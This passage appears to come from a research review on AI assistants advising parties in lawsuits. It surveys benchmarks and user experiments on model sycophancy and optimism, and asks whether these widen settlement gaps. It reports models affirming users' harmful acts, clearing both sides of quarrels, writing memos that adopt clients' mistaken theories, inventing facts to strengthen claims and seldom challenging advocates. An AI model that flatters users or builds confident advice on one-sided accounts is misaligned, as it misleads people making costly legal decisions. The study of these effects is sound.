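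These estimates cannot establish that the parties were optimistic. The draft's statistical form allows only positive gaps, so its estimates would show some joint optimism whatever the data. The model also leaves out private information and attitudes to risk. Dickinson notes that a risk-neutral optimist and an unbiased bargainer who enjoys risk can have the same minimum settlement, so researchers cannot distinguish them using settlement data alone.

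The implied beliefs are also hard to accept as literal forecasts. In cases where the patient died, the draft's estimates imply that the patient's side put the patient's chance of winning at about 90% and the doctor put it at 88%. Yet only 251 of the 1,161 court decisions in the data, about 22%, resulted in awards. Much of the difference could arise because weaker claims are more likely to go to trial. It may also come from the model's assumption that doctors never offer more than the minimum the patient would accept. If some doctors did offer more, the model would overestimate the patient's confidence.

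### The baseline of human advice

The lawyers' forecasts are the best evidence here that people with experience and real stakes are too optimistic, and the researchers collected them before AI assistants existed. A plaintiff who is too hopeful after consulting an assistant might have been just as hopeful after asking a lawyer or a friend, or without asking anyone.

A moderately slanted assistant might not look bad as a forecaster compared with a lawyer. In the study by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues, plaintiffs' lawyers overestimated their success by more than ten points, and an error of ten points was enough to cause trouble in several of the earlier examples. Lawyers have their own reasons to sound confident, since they need to attract and keep clients.

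But a lawyer may also have a financial reason to settle. Watanabe (2007), in *Estimating the Degree of Expert's Agency Problem*, studied malpractice lawyers who receive a share of the money recovered and pay the legal costs themselves. Such lawyers are less willing than their clients to pursue a case. Suppose the cyclist's lawyer takes a third of any recovery and would spend $15,000 on a trial that she has an even chance of winning. If the owner offers $40,000, the lawyer would receive about $13,300 from the settlement but expect less than $2,000 from the trial after costs. The cyclist would receive about $26,700 from the settlement and expect $33,300 from the trial.

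The lawyer's interest in settling therefore counteracts any optimism that lawyer and client share, though this does not always benefit the client. A lawyer on these terms would also refuse the cyclist's case if her chance of winning were only 10%, because the expected fee of about $3,300 would not cover the costs. An assistant pays none of the trial costs, so it loses no money by encouraging a weak claim.

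The field evidence offers no such baseline for people who would otherwise have asked a friend or nobody. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues surveyed only lawyers, and Kiser and colleagues excluded litigants without a lawyer. A friend who hears one side of the story may be as partial as a chatbot, and the accident-case experiments suggest that people reading alone are partial too, but we can't infer from either how optimistic a self-represented litigant with a real claim would be. People without a lawyer are also the most likely to have an assistant as their only adviser.

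## Tests of the models: does the answer depend on who is asking?

Researchers can ask the same assistant to forecast a lawsuit for each side and compare the answers. They can't run this test with a lawyer, because one lawyer can't represent both sides. In the kitchen dispute, they would submit the complete file once as the builder and once as the homeowner, each time asking for the chance that the builder wins. If the answers still differ after enough repetitions to average out random variation, the difference, called the role gap, must come from who is asking.

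No published study appears to have tested whether a model's estimates of win probabilities or claim values depend on who is asking. Broad surveys of sycophancy offer only indirect evidence. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 102 models, and an audit by Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did.

*Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) comes closest to testing whether a model's answer depends on who is asking. It had two models summarize 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, with four versions of each summary for different roles, such as judge and attorney. But attorneys are supposed to favour their clients, so a slant in their version may just reflect the model following instructions. The decisions also state who won, so the models had no outcome to predict. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), models played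 different people dividing goods. They favoured their own player in some cases and sacrificed that player's share in others, but they were acting as parties to the division and weren't advising anyone.

### Three faults that look alike

Suppose an assistant tells the builder that he has a 70% chance of winning, and tells the homeowner the same about her own chances. It could have gone wrong in three ways. It may favour the user, so that its estimate of the builder's chances rises when he asks and falls when she does. It may be optimistic, and overestimate the chances of whichever side it is asked about, whoever is asking. Or it may treat each party's one-sided account of the quarrel as the whole story.

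When the file is complete, the assistant has both accounts, so a missing one can't mislead it. Only leaning and optimism can remain, because they come from how the assistant turns evidence into an estimate. If it believes the story about the hot pans when the builder asks but not when the homeowner does, it is leaning towards the user.

Researchers could add a neutral user, such as a mediator, to test whether a model leans toward the person asking or is optimistic about either party's chances. In this table of invented figures, the mediator asks about each party's chance of winning, and the builder and the homeowner each ask about their own.

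| Who asks | What the assistant sees | Builder's chance | Homeowner's chance | Total above 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mediator | The complete file | 55% | 55% | 10 points |
| Each party | The complete file | 62% | 62% | 24 points |
| Each party | That party's account only | 70% | 70% | 40 points |

The mediator's two answers add up to 110%, and the extra 10 points come from general optimism. Leaning toward the asker adds 14 points and one-sided facts add 16, which brings the expectation gap to 40 points. Completing the file would remove only the 16 points from one-sided facts, less than half of the gap. If both parties asked for the builder's chance instead of their own, the optimism would raise both answers equally and cancel out, leaving a role gap of 14 points.

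An assistant can also favour one kind of party no matter who asks, which creates no role gap. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes an experiment in which models decided 99 disputes between consumers and platforms. ChatGPT ruled for the consumer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14. The next version, Opus 4.8, decided 11 cases differently from Opus 4.7, switching from the consumer to the platform in ten of them. If an assistant had the same leaning when it gave advice, both sides would get the same skewed forecast, which could make the terms of a settlement unfair.

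### Probabilities that add up to too much

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, measured something close to the mediator's row of the table. They gave 16 models 60 short scenarios about exams, businesses, health and other matters. For each one, they asked for the chance of success and, separately, for the chance of failure. Their score, which they call skew, amounts to

skew = estimate of success + estimate of failure − 100

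Fourteen models had a positive skew, ranging from 4 points for Gemini Pro 3.1 to 17 for GLM-4.7-flash. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative skews of 5 and 8 points. When a scenario stated the true rate, every model repeated it and the skew disappeared.

A positive skew means that a model rates an outcome as more likely when asked about it than when asked about its opposite. Cho and Koshiyama call this optimism, but the formula treats success and failure alike. A model that gave every venture an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure would be very optimistic and have a skew of zero.

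That may be more useful to know for a lawsuit. The builder wins exactly when the homeowner loses, so if each asks "Will I win?", the answers would create an expectation gap equal to the skew. GPT-5.4 had a skew of 10 points. Lawsuits were not among the scenarios, but if the skew carried over to them, the model's answers would put the two parties 10 points apart even if it ignored who was asking.

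Leaning towards the user does not seem to explain the skew. When Cho and Koshiyama changed the subject of the scenarios from "a person" to "you" or "your friend", the estimates of the two models they tested moved by less than 2 points. Adding a favourable sentence instead of an unfavourable one changed the estimates by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Much of that shift may be reasonable, since a founder with ten years' experience does have better prospects than a beginner. But the shift suggests that the facts a litigant leaves out could matter more than whether the assistant knows which side the litigant is on. Nobody in the scenarios had an opponent or was arguing a case, so they are a weak test of whether models lean towards the user in a dispute.

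Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and asked it to allow for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%. By their count, this removed about a third of its skew. They did not test the warning on other models.

The direction of the skew seems to depend on how developers train a model after it has learned to predict text. Cho and Koshiyama compared untuned models with their chat versions. The chat version had a lower skew in all five Qwen pairs and a higher one, by 15 to 41 points, in all four Llama pairs. Making a chatbot therefore does not inevitably produce this kind of optimism.

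### Hearing a quarrel from each side

The best-known test that swaps sides concerns moral blame. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged that none of these writers were. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other person's point of view. Eleven models then read the two versions separately and answered only whether the narrator was in the wrong. On average, they cleared both narrators in 48% of cases.

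| Model | Cleared both narrators | Accepted both narrators' framing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% | 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68% | 80% |

A model answering at random would clear both narrators in 25% of cases, so the highest rates are well above chance. The last column is based on longer replies and counts the pairs in which a model accepted both narrators' descriptions of the problem instead of questioning them. GPT-5 rarely cleared both sides when it had to give a verdict, but it usually accepted both framings. Likewise, an assistant could give two litigants similar odds and still leave each with a one-sided view of the case.

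*FIGS* (2026) criticizes ELEPHANT's scoring of single replies for counting warmth as sycophancy, and treats the paired verdicts as a more direct test. But the two narrators tell different stories, so a model that judged each story fairly on its facts might clear both narrators. Wang's *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the rate of clearing both sides by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial.

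Another experiment by Cheng and colleagues suggests that one-sided facts explain much of the result. They rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the model was no longer openly judging its user. The share of cases in which it cleared both sides fell only from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o, and rose from 67% to 68% for Llama-3.3-70B. These models' verdicts seem to have depended mostly on which side's story they read, not on who was telling it. The results for longer replies were less clear. In the third person, the share of cases in which GPT-4o accepted both framings fell from 74% to 25%, but on a separate set of posts by people whom Reddit users had blamed, it accepted the writer's framing slightly more often than it had in the original version.

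### Interviews with simulated clients

A litigant who consults an assistant rarely has the complete file, and a good adviser would ask about what is missing. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this in *DLawBench*. With 25 legal experts, they turned 461 Chinese and US court opinions into simulated consultations. For each important fact, the experts wrote down what the client believes and what the court record supports. If the kitchen dispute were one of the cases, they might write that the builder believes the homeowner ruined the worktops with hot pans, and that nobody proved any heat damage in court. The parties disagreed on about 69% of the 5,532 facts.

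The model being tested plays the lawyer, and another model plays the client, using only the client's beliefs. The lawyer can question the client for up to ten turns, then writes a memo analysing the case. Each case runs four times, with a client who is cooperative, dependent, withdrawn or adversarial. A panel of three models scores the interview and the memo against lists that the experts wrote, but no panel member scores a model from its own company. Human experts agreed with 95.5% of a sample of the panel's decisions.

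Zhang and colleagues scored 26 models. The table gives results for four of them, as percentages.

| Model | Necessary questions asked | Facts covered | Facts handled correctly | Legal issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 84 | 58 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 77 | 52 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36 | 73 | 48 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29 | 67 | 38 | 17 |

GPT-5.5 scored highest overall for legal reasoning, but even it often reported a fact without correcting the client's view of it. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a sign of sycophancy when a memo covers many more facts than it handles correctly. They say the model produces "professionally packaged error" by taking the client's story as its premise and using its knowledge of the law to support it.

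In one case, a client believed that an employer had withheld performance pay. Claude Opus 4.6 asked many relevant questions, and its memo covered 95% of the facts and made no unsupported claims. But the memo scored only 10% for handling those facts correctly and zero on the legal issues, because the model adopted the client's theory of underpaid wages without checking whether a contract or policy entitled the client to the bonus. In another case, a withdrawn client gave Kimi-K2.6 short, evasive answers about a photograph in an online report. The model filled in the unknowns to make a stronger claim, treating the report as fabricated and the person pictured as identifiable.

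Models did worse with dependent and withdrawn clients than with cooperative ones, while adversarial clients made much less difference. A client who argues seems to get better service than one who defers, which is discouraging for people who hope an assistant will draw the facts out of them.

DLawBench shows that current models can build a professional-looking case on a client's mistaken beliefs, but not how far this would move a forecast. The memos contain no scored odds, and the main results include no separate rate of sycophancy. A model may also handle a fact badly because it knows too little law, rather than because it is sycophantic. And since each consultation has only one client, the benchmark can't distinguish a model that favours its user from one that would believe anyone's account.

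### A practice judge who seldom objects

Some litigants may also use an assistant to rehearse their arguments. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had five models play US Supreme Court justices questioning an advocate, using transcripts from 62 cases. In some tests, they changed the advocate's last statement to one a real justice would have challenged. Even the best simulators objected less than 40% of the time when the advocate broke courtroom decorum, and less than 10% of the time when the advocate made political provocations or switched to arguing for the other side. The researchers call the simulators "extremely sycophantic" in *Facts & Fictions*, a plain-language account of the study.

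Sycophancy may be too simple an explanation. The simulated questions were more combative overall than those of real justices, and the best models caught over 80% of the planted errors in seven of ten categories of faulty reasoning. They could attack an argument but seldom pointed out that the advocate was behaving strangely. Overlooking an advocate's change of sides does not obviously help the advocate.

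One model in the study, gpt-oss-120b, frequently misidentified which side the advocate was on. A model that confused the builder with the homeowner could show a small role gap without being impartial, so researchers who run the role-swap test would need to check that it had correctly identified whom it was advising.

### Wording and warmth

A confident user can shift a model's answer even when the facts stay the same. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) added a sentence to each prompt that gave no new information but nudged the model towards one answer or its opposite. On a set of Reddit quarrels, Mistral Large 3 blamed the writer about three times as often when nudged towards blame as when nudged away from it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the ratio was about 1.3.

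Across six models and three sets of prompts, the effect generally grew as the wording became more certain, and it was strongest when the nudge was a command. A litigant who writes "I'm certain he's liable" may therefore get a more slanted answer than one who asks "Is he liable?" Telling the models not to be sycophantic reduced the effect in some but increased it in others. Having the model first consider what it would answer under the opposite assumption worked much better, bringing the effect close to zero in most models.

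Misleading legal material can have a similar effect. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), the models' accuracy on legal questions fell from 35.7% to 14.8% as the researchers added misleading context, a steeper decline than on medical questions. The larger models were more easily misled than the smaller ones. A litigant who gives an assistant the complete file might therefore still get a misleading answer if they add an impressive but irrelevant precedent.

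The user's mood matters less consistently. Ibrahim and colleagues, whose warmer models made more factual errors than the originals, also added personal remarks to the questions. When the user expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the originals', compared with 6.8 points without a remark. Anger, which is probably more common than sadness in lawsuits, made no significant difference. Two models trained on cold, direct answers did about as well as the originals or better, so the warmth, rather than the extra training, seems to have caused the errors. The questions covered trivia, medicine and conspiracy theories, and their answers could be verified. A warm model has more room to give a kind answer when it forecasts a close case, because there is no verifiable answer.

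### Whether newer models do better

Developers have since released stronger models than those in these studies, and the trend among the tested models is mixed. Newer models generally analysed cases better in DLawBench. In ELEPHANT, GPT-5 cleared both narrators about half as often as GPT-4o, but accepted both framings more often. Wang found that DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, cleared both sides in 49% of cases, compared with 66% for DeepSeek-V3.

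Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the two-sided test with 1,000 pairs of posts and four newer models: ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They tested each model through its consumer website and through its API, the interface that developers and researchers use. Through the API, DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both narrators in 82.3% of cases, more than DeepSeek-V3 had in the original test. On the website, it did so in 43%. ChatGPT's rate was 24 points higher on the website than through the API.

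When Klem and Peters combined this test with three other measures of social sycophancy, the website versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were all more sycophantic than the API versions. The study can't show why, but one possible reason is that companies often add their own instructions to the website versions. An earlier review that Klem and Peters cite found that 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy relied mainly on APIs. Published rates may therefore not reflect what the builder and the homeowner would see on the websites.

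## Experiments on people who consult sycophantic assistants

An assistant's slanted answers can prevent a settlement only by changing what users believe or do. The results of experiments on users seem to conflict. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies made people more certain that they were in the right and less willing to make peace. Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot, although measurably sycophantic, brought people with opposite leanings closer together.

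No published experiment appears to have measured how users rated their chances in a lawsuit, or whether they settled it, after consulting an assistant. The evidence comes from personal quarrels, political arguments and small economic decisions, so its relevance to lawsuits depends on how closely each resembles a legal dispute.

### Personal quarrels

Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 models with people. They collected 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts by Reddit users whom others had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a supervisor's signature onto a document. They counted how often replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, excluding replies that took no position.

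The models endorsed the harmful acts 47% of the time and sided with the blamed Reddit writers 51% of the time. The study's best-known figure, that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did, covers the advice requests and the Reddit posts (Stanford, 2026). It makes sense only as a difference in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a relative increase from zero cannot be calculated. For the advice requests, people endorsed the user 39% of the time and the models about 87%.

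Cheng and colleagues explained in their 2025 preprint that the human answers to the advice requests came from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columnists. A friend or relative would probably have been kinder, so the audit may overstate how much an assistant differs from the person a litigant would otherwise have asked.

The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments on 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit users had blamed the person who posted but GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their conduct, then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it live with an assistant for eight turns. The sycophantic version of the assistant endorsed users' actions about as often as leading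 commercial assistants do.

All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. For each question, the table gives the average rating after sycophantic replies minus the average after critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
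| Imagined dispute, with warm or machine-like replies | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller in the live chat about real quarrels, perhaps because people had already made up their minds and knew facts that the assistant didn't mention. Litigants are in the same position, so the live chat is the better guide to how they would respond. The messages that participants wrote to the other person are the closest thing in the study to a bargaining move. In an exploratory analysis of those messages, 75% apologized or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50% after affirmation.

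Participants trusted a reply less when it was labelled as AI-written than when the same words were attributed to a human, but it changed their judgements just as much. This is some evidence against the hope that users will discount what a chatbot tells them. Sycophancy had a stronger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective. Whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like did not significantly affect participants' judgements.

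Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice. In another exploratory analysis, the researchers found that these replies were less likely to consider the other person's perspective. A homeowner who reads such a reply might never think about the builder's view of the cracked worktops.

These experiments only compare an assistant that approved of the user with one that disapproved. The percentage changes that Cheng and colleagues report imply that people in the live chat rated themselves at about 5.2 after approval and 4.2 after criticism. The study had no group without an assistant, so it can't show how much of this difference came from sycophancy and how much from criticism. If people would have rated themselves at 5.2 without talking to an assistant, for example, sycophancy had no effect.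 The researchers tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval. An assistant that only answers the homeowner's questions may therefore seem to agree that the builder has wronged her.

### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) included a group that received no relevant advice. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were, before and after talking to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with the standard model, some with a version that affirmed their views and some with a version that questioned them. The rest talked about cats and dogs. A second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and the topics of abortion,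 immigration and universal healthcare.

Short conversations with the sycophantic versions made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable versions had the opposite effect. The sycophantic versions also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. But the standard models had no effect on political attitudes, according to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary of the study. The harmful effect therefore came from chatbots that the researchers had told to agree, so users of ordinary assistants might not experience it.

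A third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models, separated one-sided facts from validation. Some sycophantic chatbots gave facts that supported the user's view, while others validated the user without giving any. The facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, and validation accounted for most of the enjoyment. A businesslike reply that lists only the builder's best evidence could therefore mislead him more than a gushing one with no evidence.

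Rathje and colleagues also found that people saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. A litigant who gets a flattering forecast from an assistant and a discouraging one from a lawyer may likewise mistake the lawyer for the biased one.

### Thirty economic decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann tested how consulting an ordinary chatbot affects people's decisions. About 1,500 US adults each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as forecasting a company's earnings, dividing savings between a safe account and a stock fund, and deciding how much of $3 to give a stranger. For each task, participants said which way they were leaning, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to no chat, an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one before they made their final choice. The chats lasted two and a half to four minutes and used GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

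The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it, and it was more agreeable than disagreeable in all 30 tasks. The researchers then measured how far apart it left people who had started with opposite leanings. In each task, they compared the average choice of people leaning towards a higher number with that of people leaning towards a lower one. This difference resembles the expectation gap between a plaintiff and a defendant. Measured in standard deviations of the choices people made without a chat, the effect of the ordinary chatbot was

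change in the gap = effect on people leaning up − effect on people leaning down = −0.113 − 0.103 ≈ −0.22

People in both groups moved towards the other side. Without a chat, the groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart, so the chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap. If an assistant did the same in a lawsuit, a builder and a homeowner whose expectations were 40 points apart on their own would end up about 32 points apart, just under the 33-point limit for a possible settlement.

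Counting only changes that were at least marginally significant, the gap narrowed in ten tasks and widened in only one, which asked what people would pay for two bags of coffee. The effect did not differ significantly between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer.

People who used the more sycophantic chatbot ended up about as far apart as people who had no chat. The estimated difference was −0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly −0.10 to 0.04), so a large increase in the gap is unlikely. The more sycophantic chatbot was significantly less effective at narrowing the gap than the ordinary one, and the extra sycophancy removed most of the benefit of the advice.

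The ordinary chatbot's slant may also have limited how much it narrowed the gap between people. On average, 62% of the points it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. A straight line through the two results suggests that a balanced chatbot would have narrowed the gap by about 0.35 standard deviations, instead of the ordinary chatbot's 0.22, and that a chatbot would start to drive people apart once about 80% of its points were supportive. Both figures are extrapolations, since neither chatbot was that balanced or that slanted on average.

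### How biased advice could still help

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot brought people's views closer together mainly by giving them useful information. In tasks with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. People with opposite leanings also moved closer together when the chatbot gave more objective facts or more arguments against their leaning. The length of the chat made no apparent difference, so extra time to think does not seem to explain why views converged.

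The researchers suggest that users also allow for the chatbot's usual slant, like the discounting cyclist in the earlier example, so only unexpected sycophancy misleads them. People who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than less frequent users, which fits this explanation. However, the researchers did not randomly assign experience with AI, so frequent users may differ in other ways.

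If this explanation is right, the ordinary slant would do little harm in a lawsuit, as long as litigants discount good news about their own case as readily as participants discounted advice about a $3 decision.

Participants also became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves. In a lawsuit, that confidence could offset some of the benefit by making people less cautious and so less likely to settle.

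### What experts expected and what users want

Most experts did not predict these results. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. About 85% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82% expected it to drive people further apart, and only 10% predicted a narrowing at least as large as the real one. The survey drew attention to sycophancy before asking for forecasts, which may have made the experts more pessimistic. Even so, their error is a reason not to assume that a slanted answer must widen the gap between litigants.

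The chatbot was also fairly typical. The researchers sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but about three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. Sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024. This comparison covers only first replies about economic tasks, so a model could behave differently in a long conversation about a dispute with a builder.

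Participants did not want more sycophancy than the ordinary chatbot provided. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, although that difference was only marginally significant. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred sycophantic replies, but their study compared approving replies with critical ones. People may enjoy some agreement without wanting more, especially when they are trying to make the right decision.

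### Flattery and argument in spoken conversations

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 616 British participants rated, before and after, whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Some talked aloud for about ten minutes with a version of GPT-4o that maintained one of these positions, and others with a version that had no assigned position. A control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI.

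Each opinionated version moved people towards the position it defended, and the pro-feminist version had the larger effect. The version with no assigned position also moved people in a pro-feminist direction. Nearly all the conversations were sycophantic. Sycophancy affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with changes in opinion.

This is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison of sycophantic and candid assistants. When almost every conversation is sycophantic, few others remain for comparison, so a real effect could be hard to detect. Frantzi and colleagues also counted an assistant as sycophantic if it softened its disagreement so much that the user's view went effectively unchallenged. An assistant could therefore count as sycophantic even if it presented arguments against the user.

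The finding still fits the other experiments. Rathje and colleagues found that facts changed attitudes, while validation made the chat enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. An assistant could tell the homeowner that her frustration is understandable and still persuade her that the builder will probably win. If it gave the builder the same forecast, sympathizing with both of them would not widen the gap between their expectations.

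### Why the results differ

Each experiment has something in common with a lawsuit, but they differ in what they compared, what they measured, how much participants cared and where the facts came from.

| Setting | Comparison | Outcome | Personal stake | Source of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Critical assistant | Feeling in the right and willingness to repair | A past quarrel | The user |
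| Rathje and colleagues | Unrelated chat, standard assistant or critical assistant | Political attitudes and self-ratings | Political beliefs | Mostly public information |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chat or a more sycophantic assistant | Choices and forecasts | Usually a few dollars | The researchers |
| Frantzi and colleagues | Recording one's own views | Opinion of feminism | Political beliefs | Mostly public information |
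| A lawsuit | No adviser, a friend or a lawyer | A forecast and a decision about an offer | Money, blame and often anger | The user, documents and the law |

Different comparison groups may explain much of the conflict. Suppose, with invented figures, that the builder and the homeowner would be 40 points apart if they consulted nobody, 32 points apart after using ordinary assistants and 15 points apart after using candid ones. Ordinary assistants would narrow the gap, but by much less than candid ones. Conlon and Schwardmann's result and Cheng and colleagues' result could therefore both hold in the same dispute.

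The right benchmark depends on what the assistant replaces. If the builder would otherwise have decided alone, it is the group without a chat. If he would have paid a solicitor who told him bluntly that his case was weak, the critical assistant is a closer benchmark. JUSTICE found that chatbot users were less likely to consult a solicitor, which makes the second case plausible, although real lawyers are often overconfident too.

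The difference between beliefs and choices probably explains less. Some of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks were forecasts, and people's guesses about what other participants would choose also moved closer together, by 0.11 standard deviations. A litigant who forecasts a judge's decision is also guessing what someone else will choose. But people can like advice without acting on it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with 572 participants, some of whom acted as advisers. The others decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity, after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, a person or nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave to the charity.

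Cheng and colleagues measured people's sense of being in the right. That feeling may matter as much for settlement as people's forecasts do, because views of fairness predicted impasse well in the accident-case experiments. Most of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks did not involve an opponent whom participants could resent.

Personal stakes are another reason to be cautious about Conlon and Schwardmann's result. Someone leaning towards giving away $2 instead of $1 has little to defend, whereas a builder has his reputation and $12,000 at stake, and may also want to believe his assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann found no difference between moral and other tasks, but this is only modest reassurance, because the moral tasks involved matters such as generosity and public policy, and nobody accused the participants of wrongdoing. They acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's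 identities are involved.

Where the assistant gets its facts may matter most. In their experiment, the default opening message gave the chatbot an accurate account of the task as well as the user's leaning, so it could apply the rules and do the calculations needed to correct mistakes. In Cheng and colleagues' live chat, the assistant had only the user's account of the quarrel, so it had much less information with which to correct the user.

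A litigant can ask either kind of question. An assistant might bring the builder and the homeowner closer to agreement on what courts usually award for a damaged kitchen, because both lack that information and it can give them the same answer. It might move them further from agreement on whether hot pans caused the cracks, because each has told it a different story. This is an inference from the two studies. Finding out which effect is larger would require a bargaining experiment that included people with no assistant and people with a candid one.

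### Experiments closer to a negotiation

Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, studied a situation somewhat closer to a dispute. They asked 38 students to prepare for a negotiation with two fictional roommates about chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty students talked to an AI mediator for eight to ten minutes, and 18 talked to a professional mediator. Affirming content appeared in 36.6% of the AI's messages and 18.9% of the human mediators'.

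Students rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation. The average rating rose by 0.20 with the AI and fell by 0.36 with the human mediators. Bergen and Kraus interpret the increase as a sign of entrenchment. Someone who decides that chores, guests and quiet hours are all vital has less to trade. But the sample was small, the AI and human mediators differed in other ways besides how often they affirmed people, and the students never negotiated. The AI group also became more confident that everyone could reach a good outcome, which does not suggest entrenchment.

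In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 participants bargained in three-person trading games, helped by an AI that suggested moves, commented on their ideas or negotiated for them. The groups' combined gains rose significantly only when the AI negotiated for them, because people often changed or ignored its suggestions. A litigant may likewise ignore an assistant's advice to accept or refuse an offer. However, participants had no court judgment to forecast, and the AI's advice was not deliberately sycophantic.

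An assistant that hears both sides can instead help them agree on new terms. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, had 344 people negotiate the sale of a web domain. After some pairs had reached a deal, an AI interviewed the buyer and the seller separately and proposed a revised agreement, which both accepted 87% of the time. These pairs had already agreed, and the AI worked for both sides, so the result is weak evidence about two litigants with separate assistants.

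Nearly all these conversations lasted minutes, while a lawsuit can last years. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, provides some evidence on longer use. Its five preregistered studies, with 3,075 participants, included a three-week study of a representative US sample and found that sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships. A homeowner who has grown used to an assistant's easy support may find it harder to sit through a difficult conversation with the builder, even if her estimate of her chances of winning never changes.

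## Court records, user posts and reports from practice

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many more people have sued in the US federal courts without a lawyer. Unlike the volunteers in the experiments, these plaintiffs have real claims, and some used an assistant to draft their complaints. But court records don't show what an assistant told a plaintiff or which offers the plaintiff refused. Reddit posts, lawyers' accounts and a lawsuit against OpenAI provide some of that detail, though for far fewer people.

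### More plaintiffs without lawyers

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) examined about 2.8 million US federal civil cases from fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs represented themselves ("pro se") in 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.94% afterwards. By the last quarter of fiscal year 2025, the share was 22.3%.

The share had been almost flat for years before ChatGPT appeared. It then began to climb by about three percentage points a year, without an initial jump, as one might expect if people were gradually taking up a new tool. The share rose from 28.2% to 35.6% in civil rights cases, barely changed in intellectual property cases, and fell in social security and immigration cases.

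Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found a similar rise and counted plaintiffs and defendants separately. Cases in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer rose from an average of 19,705 a year in 2015–2022 to 39,167 in 2025. Cases in which only the defendant lacked one fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Any effect of AI on self-represented defendants would therefore be hard to find in these figures.

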